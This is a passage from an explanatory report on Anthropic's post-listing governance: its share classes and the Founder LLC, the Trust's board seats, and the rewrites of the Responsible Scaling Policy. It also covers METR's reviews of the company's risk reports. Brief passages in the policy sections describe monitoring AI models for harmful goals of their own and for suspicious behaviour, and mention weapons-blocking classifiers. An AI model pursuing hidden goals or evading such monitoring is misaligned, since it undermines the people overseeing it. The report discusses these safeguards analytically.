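On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the Trust was subject to provisions the company hadn't disclosed. The prospectus then disclosed several of the Trust's rules, including how trustees choose new members and how long they serve. It gives outsiders a much better account than they had in 2024. But it was written to sell shares and can't substitute for the agreement itself, especially when the dispute is about exceptions and percentages.

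Stein-Perlman and loops both called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. As a fallback, Stein-Perlman suggested letting an auditor read it and publish an opinion. The full text would show who can amend the agreement, whether the board must approve amendments, how large a stake shareholders must hold to sue the trustees, and how much information the company can withhold from them.

Loops also asked for the Voting Agreement. The September charter implies that the Trust is a party to it, and loops noted that it might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Such contracts are common among investors in private companies, and this one may have ended or changed with the listing. If it is still in force unchanged, the trustees could have less choice over which directors they appoint than the charter suggests.

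## Who holds the votes after the listing

The trust agreement is still private, but Anthropic set out in its prospectus who can vote on what. The company has five classes of shares. Classes A and N give their holders part of the company's value, while E, F and T carry only votes. Most of the terms below come from the prospectus and from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

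| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full | None | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | On conversion |
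| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | None | – | – |
| F | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None | – | Once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| T | The Trust | Fills most board seats, one of them with the nominating committee's consent | None | Only with the Trust's consent, under the September charter | No end date |

Popular AI warns against adding the founders' power to the Trust's as if both were percentages of one vote. The Class F share decides general shareholder questions and the election of three directors, but it has no part in electing the Trust's directors. The Class T share has no part in the matters the Class F share decides.

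### How the Class F share works

Founders who keep control of a listed company usually hold shares that carry extra votes, often ten each. Their control shrinks as the company issues new stock. Founders who own 10% of a company through ten-vote shares have about 53% of the vote. If the company then doubles its share count to raise money, their stake falls to 5% and their vote to about 34%.

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic will probably have to sell more stock to pay for compute, but the founders would keep their majority even if it sold that stock at a low price.

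Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own about 10% of the company. He reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that the 846.8 million non-voting shares in Anthropic's public benefit fund are about 5% of the company. The founders can vote their Class A shares too, so they would have at least 55% or so of the general vote if they all agreed. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities.

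If the founders give away 80% of their equity, as they have promised, their combined stake will fall to about 2%, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the general vote. A founder can give away as much as 98% and keep a say in how the Class F share is voted. If all seven did that, people who owned about 0.2% of Anthropic would have a majority of the general vote. This makes it easier for the founders to be generous, because they can give away most of their stock and stay in control. It also means they might one day bear almost none of the financial cost of their mistakes.

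The seven members of the Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four can control it, as Wise pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann isn't a member, though he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

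If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes, which make up 50.1% of the total, follow the split among the Class A votes. If Class A holders vote 70% to 30% in favour of a proposal, for example, the final result is also 70% to 30%. With seven founders voting yes or no, this can happen only if somebody abstains, but once one of them leaves, the other six could split evenly.

Public shareholders therefore decide general votes whenever the founders are deadlocked. This is a sensible way to settle ordinary disagreements but less suitable for disputes about safety. The founders are most likely to split over the hardest questions, and those decisions would then pass to the investors whose influence the Class F share otherwise blocks.

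A founder loses their place in the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus. Control becomes more concentrated as members leave. Any three members can direct the share when five remain, and any two can when three remain.

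The Class F share ends once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. But Reuters described the test as applying to the co-founders "or their successors". If successors can take a departed founder's place, the share could last much longer than the founders' careers. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic "indefinitely", largely through this share.

When the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size. Directors will serve three-year terms, and shareholders will vote on one group each year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to discourage hostile takeovers. An investor with enough votes could replace the three directors outside the Trust's seats at a single meeting if they all faced election every year, but would have to win at three annual meetings in a row if each belonged to a different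 group.

Even then, the investor would control only three of seven seats. Control of Anthropic would pass mainly from the founders to the Trust, and public shareholders would gain much less. Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run the company at that stage, though he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### A shareholder proposal with 90% support

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish the trust agreement, and 90% of Class A votes support it. Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, so those supporters have 44.9% of the total. The result depends on how the founders cast the Class F votes.

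| Founders' decision on Class F | Total for | Total against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| For | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| No majority among them | 90.0% | 10.0% |

The founders own about a tenth of Class A, so 90% support for a proposal could mean that practically every other shareholder voted for it, yet four founders could still defeat it. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

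A proposal like this usually wouldn't bind the board even if it passed, because most shareholder proposals at American companies are only requests. But boards often act on a request that wins a large majority, since shareholders can vote against directors who ignore it. Anthropic's directors don't face that threat from public shareholders.

### Electing a director outside the Trust's seats

The founders can also choose three of the seven directors. If an investment fund nominated its own candidate for one of these seats and that candidate won 95% of Class A votes, the founders' choice would still win, with 52.6% of the total vote to 47.4%.

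The listing gave the founders more influence over the board. Investors used to elect Yasmin Razavi to a seat of their own, separately from the two Amodeis. Class F and Class A holders now vote together on all three seats, so the founders decide who fills the investors' old seat. The September draft of the prospectus didn't name anyone for it.

The founders could pick an independent investor for that seat, and they might find one useful. But a director who owes the seat to the founders may lose it at the next election for annoying them, a risk that a director chosen by shareholders doesn't face.

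### A takeover bid

If a rival proposed a merger at about $2.3 trillion, 30% more than Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading, Delaware law would generally require the board's approval and then a majority of the voting power. If shareholders vote on the merger as they do on general matters, four founders could block it even if the board and every other shareholder supported it.

If the board approved a sale, the founders could also push it through against the opposition of every other shareholder, because the Class F share alone would supply the necessary majority. They would have a financial reason to want a good price, since the Class F share carries no economic rights and they would be paid only for their ordinary stock. That reason would weaken as they gave their stock away.

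The rival could instead try to bypass the board by buying shares directly. If it bought every share the founders don't own, including the Class N shares that would convert on sale, it would own about 90% of Anthropic but have about 45% of the general vote, and it could not elect any directors.

A bidder would have a better chance if it bought out the founders. If five of the seven sold their shares and lost their places in the Founder LLC, leaving only two members, the Class F share would end after 90 days unless successors joined. The bidder could then win the three seats outside the Trust's control, but would still need one of the Trust's four seats or enough votes to overrule the Trust to run the company. A hostile takeover is therefore very unlikely to succeed while either the founders or the trustees oppose it.

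### When the founders and the Trust disagree

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a new model by six months and the founders want to release it. Such decisions don't normally go to a shareholder vote, so the founders' 50.1% wouldn't directly settle the dispute. The board would take it up if executives or directors raised it.

If the three directors chosen by the founders voted to release and the three chosen by the Trust alone voted to wait, the seventh director would decide. The Trust can appoint that director only with the nominating committee's consent.

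The founders have the advantage if the seventh seat is empty. If Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could still break ties after the listing, he could decide to release the model. Otherwise, a 3–3 vote would leave the board unable to order a delay, and the executives could release it unless another rule required the board's approval. The nominating committee could keep the seat empty by refusing to approve the Trust's candidates.

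The trustees therefore need a fourth director to stop a release, while the founders may only need to prevent a majority against them. The trustees would be in a much stronger position if Anthropic required board approval to release its most capable models. A tied vote would then stop the release, as long as the chief executive couldn't break the tie.

If the dispute continued, the founders could also try to persuade employees to join them in overruling the Trust. The trustees have no similar way to take away the founders' Class F share.

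### Controlled-company status and the committees

As a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rules that a majority of directors be independent and that independent directors set executive pay, as well as from its rule on nominations. The exemption applies when one person, group or company has more than half the votes for electing directors, on the reasoning that such a holder can choose the board anyway.

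At Anthropic, the Trust's votes trigger the exemption. This is perverse because the founders set up the Trust partly to check management, yet its votes allow Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, to sit on the nominating committee.

Nasdaq allows the committee to include directors who aren't independent, but Anthropic could appoint only independent ones, as most listed companies must. Because the Trust needs the committee's consent to get its fourth director, this would be one of the simplest ways to make the Trust's majority more independent of the founders. The founders could still block a takeover or protect the company from impatient shareholders.

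The safety and risk committee is more independent. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Trust fills both of their seats, and neither works for Anthropic. A researcher who believed that executives were hiding a danger could take the evidence to two directors who don't owe their positions to those executives.

But unless the board has given their committee the power to order a delay, the two directors would need two more votes. The committee is most useful for making sure other directors hear about a problem early, which depends on employees and executives bringing it the right information. Reed Hastings, another of the Trust's choices, is the lead independent director. He could use that position to get the board to consider the committee's concerns properly, though his vote would bring the total only to three.

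### What returns at other companies can show

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, yet many companies now go public with them. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, as did 41% of all newly listed companies. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%.

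Ritter also found that since 1980, shares of technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over the first three years after listing. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

This doesn't show that founder control caused the better returns. Investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights when they are eager to own a company, so founders with the most promising businesses find it easiest to keep control. Those businesses might have done just as well with ordinary shares. A few very large successes can also raise an average a lot, and three years is too short to show what happens when a founder stays in charge for decades.

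The figures are still useful evidence against the claim that unequal votes reliably hurt investors. They suggest that founder control alone needn't make it much harder for Anthropic to raise money. But most of the companies in the data were trying to make money for their shareholders, while Anthropic's founders have reserved the right to put humanity's interests first. Returns also don't measure harm to people who own no shares, so a company that released a dangerous product could still count as a success in this data if its investors earned high returns for three years.

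### Whether founder control protects the mission

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company was expected to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. The Class F share means the founders don't need those investors' votes to take a patient approach, although investors can still sell their stock.

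There is a good case for this arrangement. A fund that bought shares last week may know little about AI safety and plan to sell within a year, while the founders have worked on it for years. Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk kept control after the listing. Dario Amodei needs at least three colleagues to agree before he can direct the Class F share, and any of them can argue with him in private without risking a fall in the share price.

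The shareholders who lost influence also gave some consent to the structure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special class of shares. Later buyers could read the terms before they invested. People whom an unsafe model might harm never had a similar choice, so investors' consent is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for the public.

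Critics worry more about the founders' own mistakes. Wise argued that because public shareholders can't change who holds control, they must take the founders' suitability on faith. The seven founders also left OpenAI together, have stayed together for more than five years, and probably all have much of their reputation and wealth tied to Anthropic. Their similar experiences and incentives make them a weaker check on each other than seven strangers would be.

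The board can dismiss the chief executive, and a founder removed for "cause" loses a place in the Founder LLC. But an ordinary dismissal isn't among the grounds that Reuters listed. On those terms, the board could fire Dario Amodei for poor judgement and he would keep his vote in the LLC. He and three other founders could then use the Class F share to keep him on the board.

Outside shareholders can also be more cautious than a company's founders. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, Ya Libnan reports, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues at annual meetings. Those shareholders couldn't force a change because Mark Zuckerberg controlled the vote. At Anthropic, neither funds worried about catastrophic risk nor funds that wanted faster releases would be able to outvote the founders. Large funds that own shares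 in thousands of companies have a financial reason to care about catastrophic risk, since a disaster caused by AI could hurt most of their other investments.

The Class F share protects well against shareholders who want Anthropic to take more risks than its founders do. It makes things worse if the founders become too willing to take risks, because it removes a group that might have objected. The listing didn't create that danger, since the founders already ran Anthropic, but it gave them the deciding votes for a board seat that investors used to fill and left the Trust as the main formal check on them.

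## How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed as the company grew

The founders and the Trust decide who runs Anthropic, but the charter sets no test for when a model is too dangerous to train or sell. Anthropic wrote its own rules for that, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy bases the safeguards for a model on what the model can do, and Anthropic has revised it at least eight times. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training stronger models if its safeguards weren't ready.

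That promise mattered because Delaware law lets directors delay a model but almost never requires them to. The RSP was the closest thing Anthropic had to an obligation, though the company had imposed it on itself and could lift it.

| Version | Trigger for stronger safeguards | If the safeguards weren't ready | Exceptions | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model that made catastrophic misuse much easier or showed early autonomy | Pause training or delay release | Changes needed the board's approval, after it consulted the Trust | Mostly Anthropic's own staff |
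| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A model that crossed a threshold for weapons or automated AI research | Find equally good interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer judged interim measures | Staff, plus a regular outside review of procedures |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Similar thresholds | No general duty to pause | Few binding rules left that needed one | Outside reviewers for some reports |

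### The early versions

Anthropic modelled the first version of the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude was then at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, though these were not yet of much practical use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or if it could carry out some tasks autonomously. Anthropic would then need better protection against misuse and against theft of the model, and would pause if it couldn't provide it.

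This was a clear promise, but it was easy to make in 2023 because no Claude model was close to ASL-3. Anthropic also allowed itself to loosen the rules, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe.

Anthropic struggled to follow the policy exactly in its first year. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short by October 2024. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it hadn't designed its tests to show that a model was a safe margin below the danger level. The policy had called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet measure this with confidence.

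These lapses were minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But it dealt with the late tests partly by changing the rule to require testing every six months instead of every three.

Version 2.0 replaced the broad definition of ASL-3 with separate thresholds for particular dangers, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for AI that could do AI research. If a safeguard was missing, Anthropic could now use interim measures that its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer thought worked equally well. It also wrote in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the total risk.

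SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, after this version came out. It did so partly because Anthropic had replaced some precise tests with vaguer descriptions. Some later accounts wrongly link the cut to the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI moved to a percentage scale in 2025, and its scores from the two years aren't directly comparable. That July it gave Anthropic 35%, the highest score of any company it rated but still in its "weak" category.

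Anthropic revised the policy again in March 2025, splitting the research threshold into a lower one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for AI that dramatically sped up progress. In May, another revision narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

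### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Eight days after that May revision, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and used the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it hadn't established that the model had done so. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone.

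To reduce misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's responses and block dangerous material about weapons. To make theft harder, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

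This is good evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. The company had to have the safeguards ready by launch, and it applied them while the evidence was still ambiguous. The classifiers also cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate scientists.

But Opus 4 didn't test the promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready in time. Anthropic called its late change to the insider rule minor, and the narrower rule may have been more realistic, since defending against a sophisticated insider is extremely difficult. The change still makes the success less impressive, because a company is unlikely to fail a standard that it can adjust the week before it has to meet it.

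### How the 2026 rewrite ended the commitment to pause

In the old policy, Anthropic set out the safeguards it needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and promised to pause development if it didn't have them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the February 2026 version as the most significant update to the policy so far.

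Anthropic now separates what it promises to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists most of the strictest safeguards as recommendations for "industry-wide safety", while the company's own commitments centre on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports.

The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around Claude's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty. The bounty pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September.

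That is a concrete achievement on a difficult research problem, and a policy built around minimum standards might not have encouraged it. But unlike the old promise, the Roadmap would have let Anthropic keep training and selling models if it had missed the deadline, provided it explained the delay or changed the goal.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic estimates the danger from all its deployed models together and explains why it thinks the risk is acceptable. Outside experts review some of these reports. Since April 2026, those experts have needed the Trust's approval.

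In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It is strange to leave the first condition to the company's own judgement, because executives who wanted to release a model could nearly always point to a rival with better scores on some benchmark.

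In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. There was already little doubt that Delaware law allowed this.

### Why Anthropic says it won't pause alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe. If other developers continued without strong safeguards, the least careful of them would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose the frontier models and influence that Anthropic's founders thought safety work needed.

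Anthropic's leaders say they would slow down along with everyone else. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei signed it with several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They signed as individuals, so the statement didn't commit their companies.

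Anthropic as a company took a similar position, writing that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, according to Fortune. Its Anthropic Institute wrote in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors that it expected the company to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, Lawfare reports. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

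This position has a lot of merit. If five companies are about equally advanced and one stops development for a year, the other four will probably reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time as they would have anyway. Customers would move to them, and researchers might too. An agreement covering all five would delay those capabilities longer and set each company back less.

The slowdown would be hard to arrange because so many others would have to cooperate. Competition authorities would have to allow the agreement, someone would have to work out how to verify it, and every developer near the frontier, including those in China, would have to join. If any of them refused, the slowdown could fail, and Anthropic would then carry on as before without breaking a promise.

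The argument about rivals is also much weaker against holding one model back for six months because testers found something alarming than against a long halt to all research. The benefit of not releasing a dangerous model doesn't depend on everyone else holding theirs back. Anthropic could comfortably pay for a six-month delay, so it could have promised one, but it chose to do so only for the case in which it leads the race.

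In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The essay proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. A law would solve the problem of rivals within one country and take the decision to hold a model back away from people with shares in the company. Until there is such a law, that decision depends mostly on Anthropic's willingness.

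### Whether Anthropic loosened its promises because they became costly

Critics think the company kept its commitments while they were cheap and dropped them when they began to matter. The dates fit that reading.

| Date | The policy | The business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | First version, with a promise to pause | $41 million of revenue that year |
| October 2024 | Longer gap between tests, interim measures allowed | Run-rate revenue reached $1 billion by year end |
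| May 2025 | Narrower security rule, first use of ASL-3 | $61.5 billion valuation, Claude Code three months old |
| February 2026 | End of the general promise to pause | $380 billion valuation, $14 billion run rate |
| November 2026 | Research threshold met | Nasdaq listing nine days later |

But Anthropic was growing so fast in these years that almost any change it made would have come just after some commercial milestone. Its models were also becoming more capable, which gave it reasons unrelated to revenue to revise the policy.

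Events in February 2026 are better evidence for the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower research threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later it published the rewrite, giving up the promise to pause at about the time it might have had to start worrying about keeping it.

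The company's defenders reply that the early rules were badly specified. Anthropic wrote them before anyone had much experience of testing for catastrophic risk, and some proved impossible to measure. A strict rule attached to a vague test can do harm, because staff argue about whether a model technically crossed a line instead of reducing the danger. An employee who led the rewrite said that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work and he had pushed for the change for about a year. That would date the idea to early 2025, when Anthropic was a much smaller business.

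This defence works well for the 2024 changes, but it doesn't explain the main change of 2026. Anthropic could have replaced a bad test with a better one and kept the promise to pause if a model failed it. It dropped the promise because of competitors, a reason that would apply even to a perfectly specified rule.

The two sides also disagree about how firm the original promise was. Defenders say Anthropic never meant to bind itself regardless of what rivals did, though they admit it let people believe otherwise. The 2024 footnote about competitors supports their account. Critics answer that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so plainly. That seems fair, since readers shouldn't have to find the most important exception to a safety promise in a footnote.

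The belief that a unilateral pause is useless is convenient for a company with large bills and customers who can leave at short notice. Critics can make this point without assuming bad faith.

### What METR found

Without the promise to pause, much depends on whether Anthropic's Risk Reports are accurate. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed parts of two of them.

The February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but that evidence that came out later persuaded it.

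The August report addressed the harder question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

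METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. The public wording was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the company's estimate was so close to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also said Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

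METR then looked at the months that followed. From August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Deciding which research is worth doing is not that kind of task, so the finding may not apply to it.

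The main public evidence is an index that combines many test results into one score, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That figure depends heavily on how one treats the difficulty of the tests, and other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October.

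Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

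The explanation is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in careless hands. It would also be very valuable to a competitor, so safety and commercial secrecy are both reasons to redact it, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more. METR did keep the right to say where a redaction affected its conclusions. These terms were better than those for another review of the August report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also of METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, although it removed nothing.

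### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

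*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's wording changed over 15 days. In the first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says it is not close to doing. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues. Doubling each researcher's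 output wouldn't be enough, because researchers would still have to wait for training runs to test new ideas, and many of those ideas fail.

It makes sense to count expected progress, because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old, and a rule that required proof would take effect too late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors reading a securities filing got the news before people who follow Anthropic's safety work.

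Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks on whether its models have acquired harmful goals, and progress reports that outsiders can review. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

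The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, though Anthropic defined the acceleration differently. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to have, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. If Anthropic couldn't provide that, the old promise to pause would have applied. This is the clearest practical difference between the two versions, and it mattered less than nine months after the rewrite.

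Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want the acceleration. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. On that reading, the business plan aims for the same acceleration that the safety policy treats as a warning sign.

### What the text of a voluntary policy can prove

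Anthropic can change the RSP with its board's approval, and outsiders generally can't force the company to follow it. The policy therefore can't show that Anthropic will be careful, but it can show what would count as breaking a promise. The 2026 version is weaker in this respect. If Anthropic had trained a dangerous model without the required safeguards, it would clearly have broken the old policy. It could do the same now without breaking the new policy, as long as it published an honest report about the risk.

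The new version requires Anthropic to disclose more, which makes it stronger in one respect. In 2023 the company published little about its overall level of risk, and no outside body had the access METR later had. A more candid August report would have misled fewer people, but without the reporting system METR would have had no public claim to correct.

The listing may help too. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to keep its safety claims accurate. That may be why the threshold statement appeared first in the prospectus. But the listing gives nobody a way to sue Anthropic for carrying on after truthfully disclosing a danger.

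## Decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted

Anthropic's actions when caution cost it money are better evidence of how it will behave than a policy it can rewrite. The strongest evidence comes from decisions that a company interested only in profit would probably have made differently. Such a company might also have made a sacrifice that cost little or brought in customers.

### Holding back the first Claude

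In 2022, Anthropic kept the first Claude for its own safety research, although it was better than any chatbot the public had used. The company explained in *Core views* that it did not want to speed up AI progress. By the time it released Claude publicly in March 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

The delay probably lost Anthropic its best chance at the consumer market, which turned out to be very valuable. But nobody knew in 2022 how large that market would be, so Anthropic's founders weren't turning down revenue they could foresee. When they decided to delay, the company had about 40 employees, no customers and $580 million from a recent funding round. Even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its success surprised OpenAI's own staff.

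The delay also failed to prevent a race, because ChatGPT started one. One could reasonably conclude that a company achieves little by holding back on its own. Anthropic gave this justification when it dropped its promise to pause in 2026.

### Releasing models at the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that its largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it used. This upset some people who had thought Anthropic would stay slightly behind its rivals. Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, said Amodei had given him the impression that the company wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

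Anthropic never published such a promise. *Core views* came closest, stating that the company generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. A reader could take that as a policy about papers rather than products. Still, Moskovitz knew the company well, and his impression would have reassured other investors and recruits who worried about a race.

Most of Anthropic's business was at stake. Its run-rate revenue grew more than tenfold during 2024, and it would have struggled to grow that fast if it had deliberately kept its model behind the best one available. The founding plan had always included frontier models, so the release was consistent with what Anthropic had written, though some people believed they had been told otherwise.

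### Lobbying on California's AI bills

Lobbying doesn't directly earn revenue, but it affects what a company will later have to spend or risk. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits if they were careless. The original version would have let the state sue a developer over poor precautions before anything went wrong.

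That July, Anthropic asked for major changes to the bill. It wanted the state to focus on companies whose carelessness had led to a catastrophe, and it opposed creating a new agency to oversee frontier models. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted many of the changes. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

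Supporters of the original bill thought Anthropic had weakened it to protect itself. The changes did reduce Anthropic's legal exposure, and a law that applies mainly after a catastrophe fits poorly with its view that the worst catastrophes might be irreversible. Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might have enforced the wrong ones. The company also came closer to supporting the bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta, which all opposed it.

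A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower replacement, and Newsom signed it. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law required few changes at Anthropic and mostly made competitors do what it was doing.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. Critics in the effective altruism movement made nearly the opposite complaint. The forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a post arguing that Anthropic's leaders broke or quietly walked back safety commitments, misled stakeholders and lobbied against strong measures.

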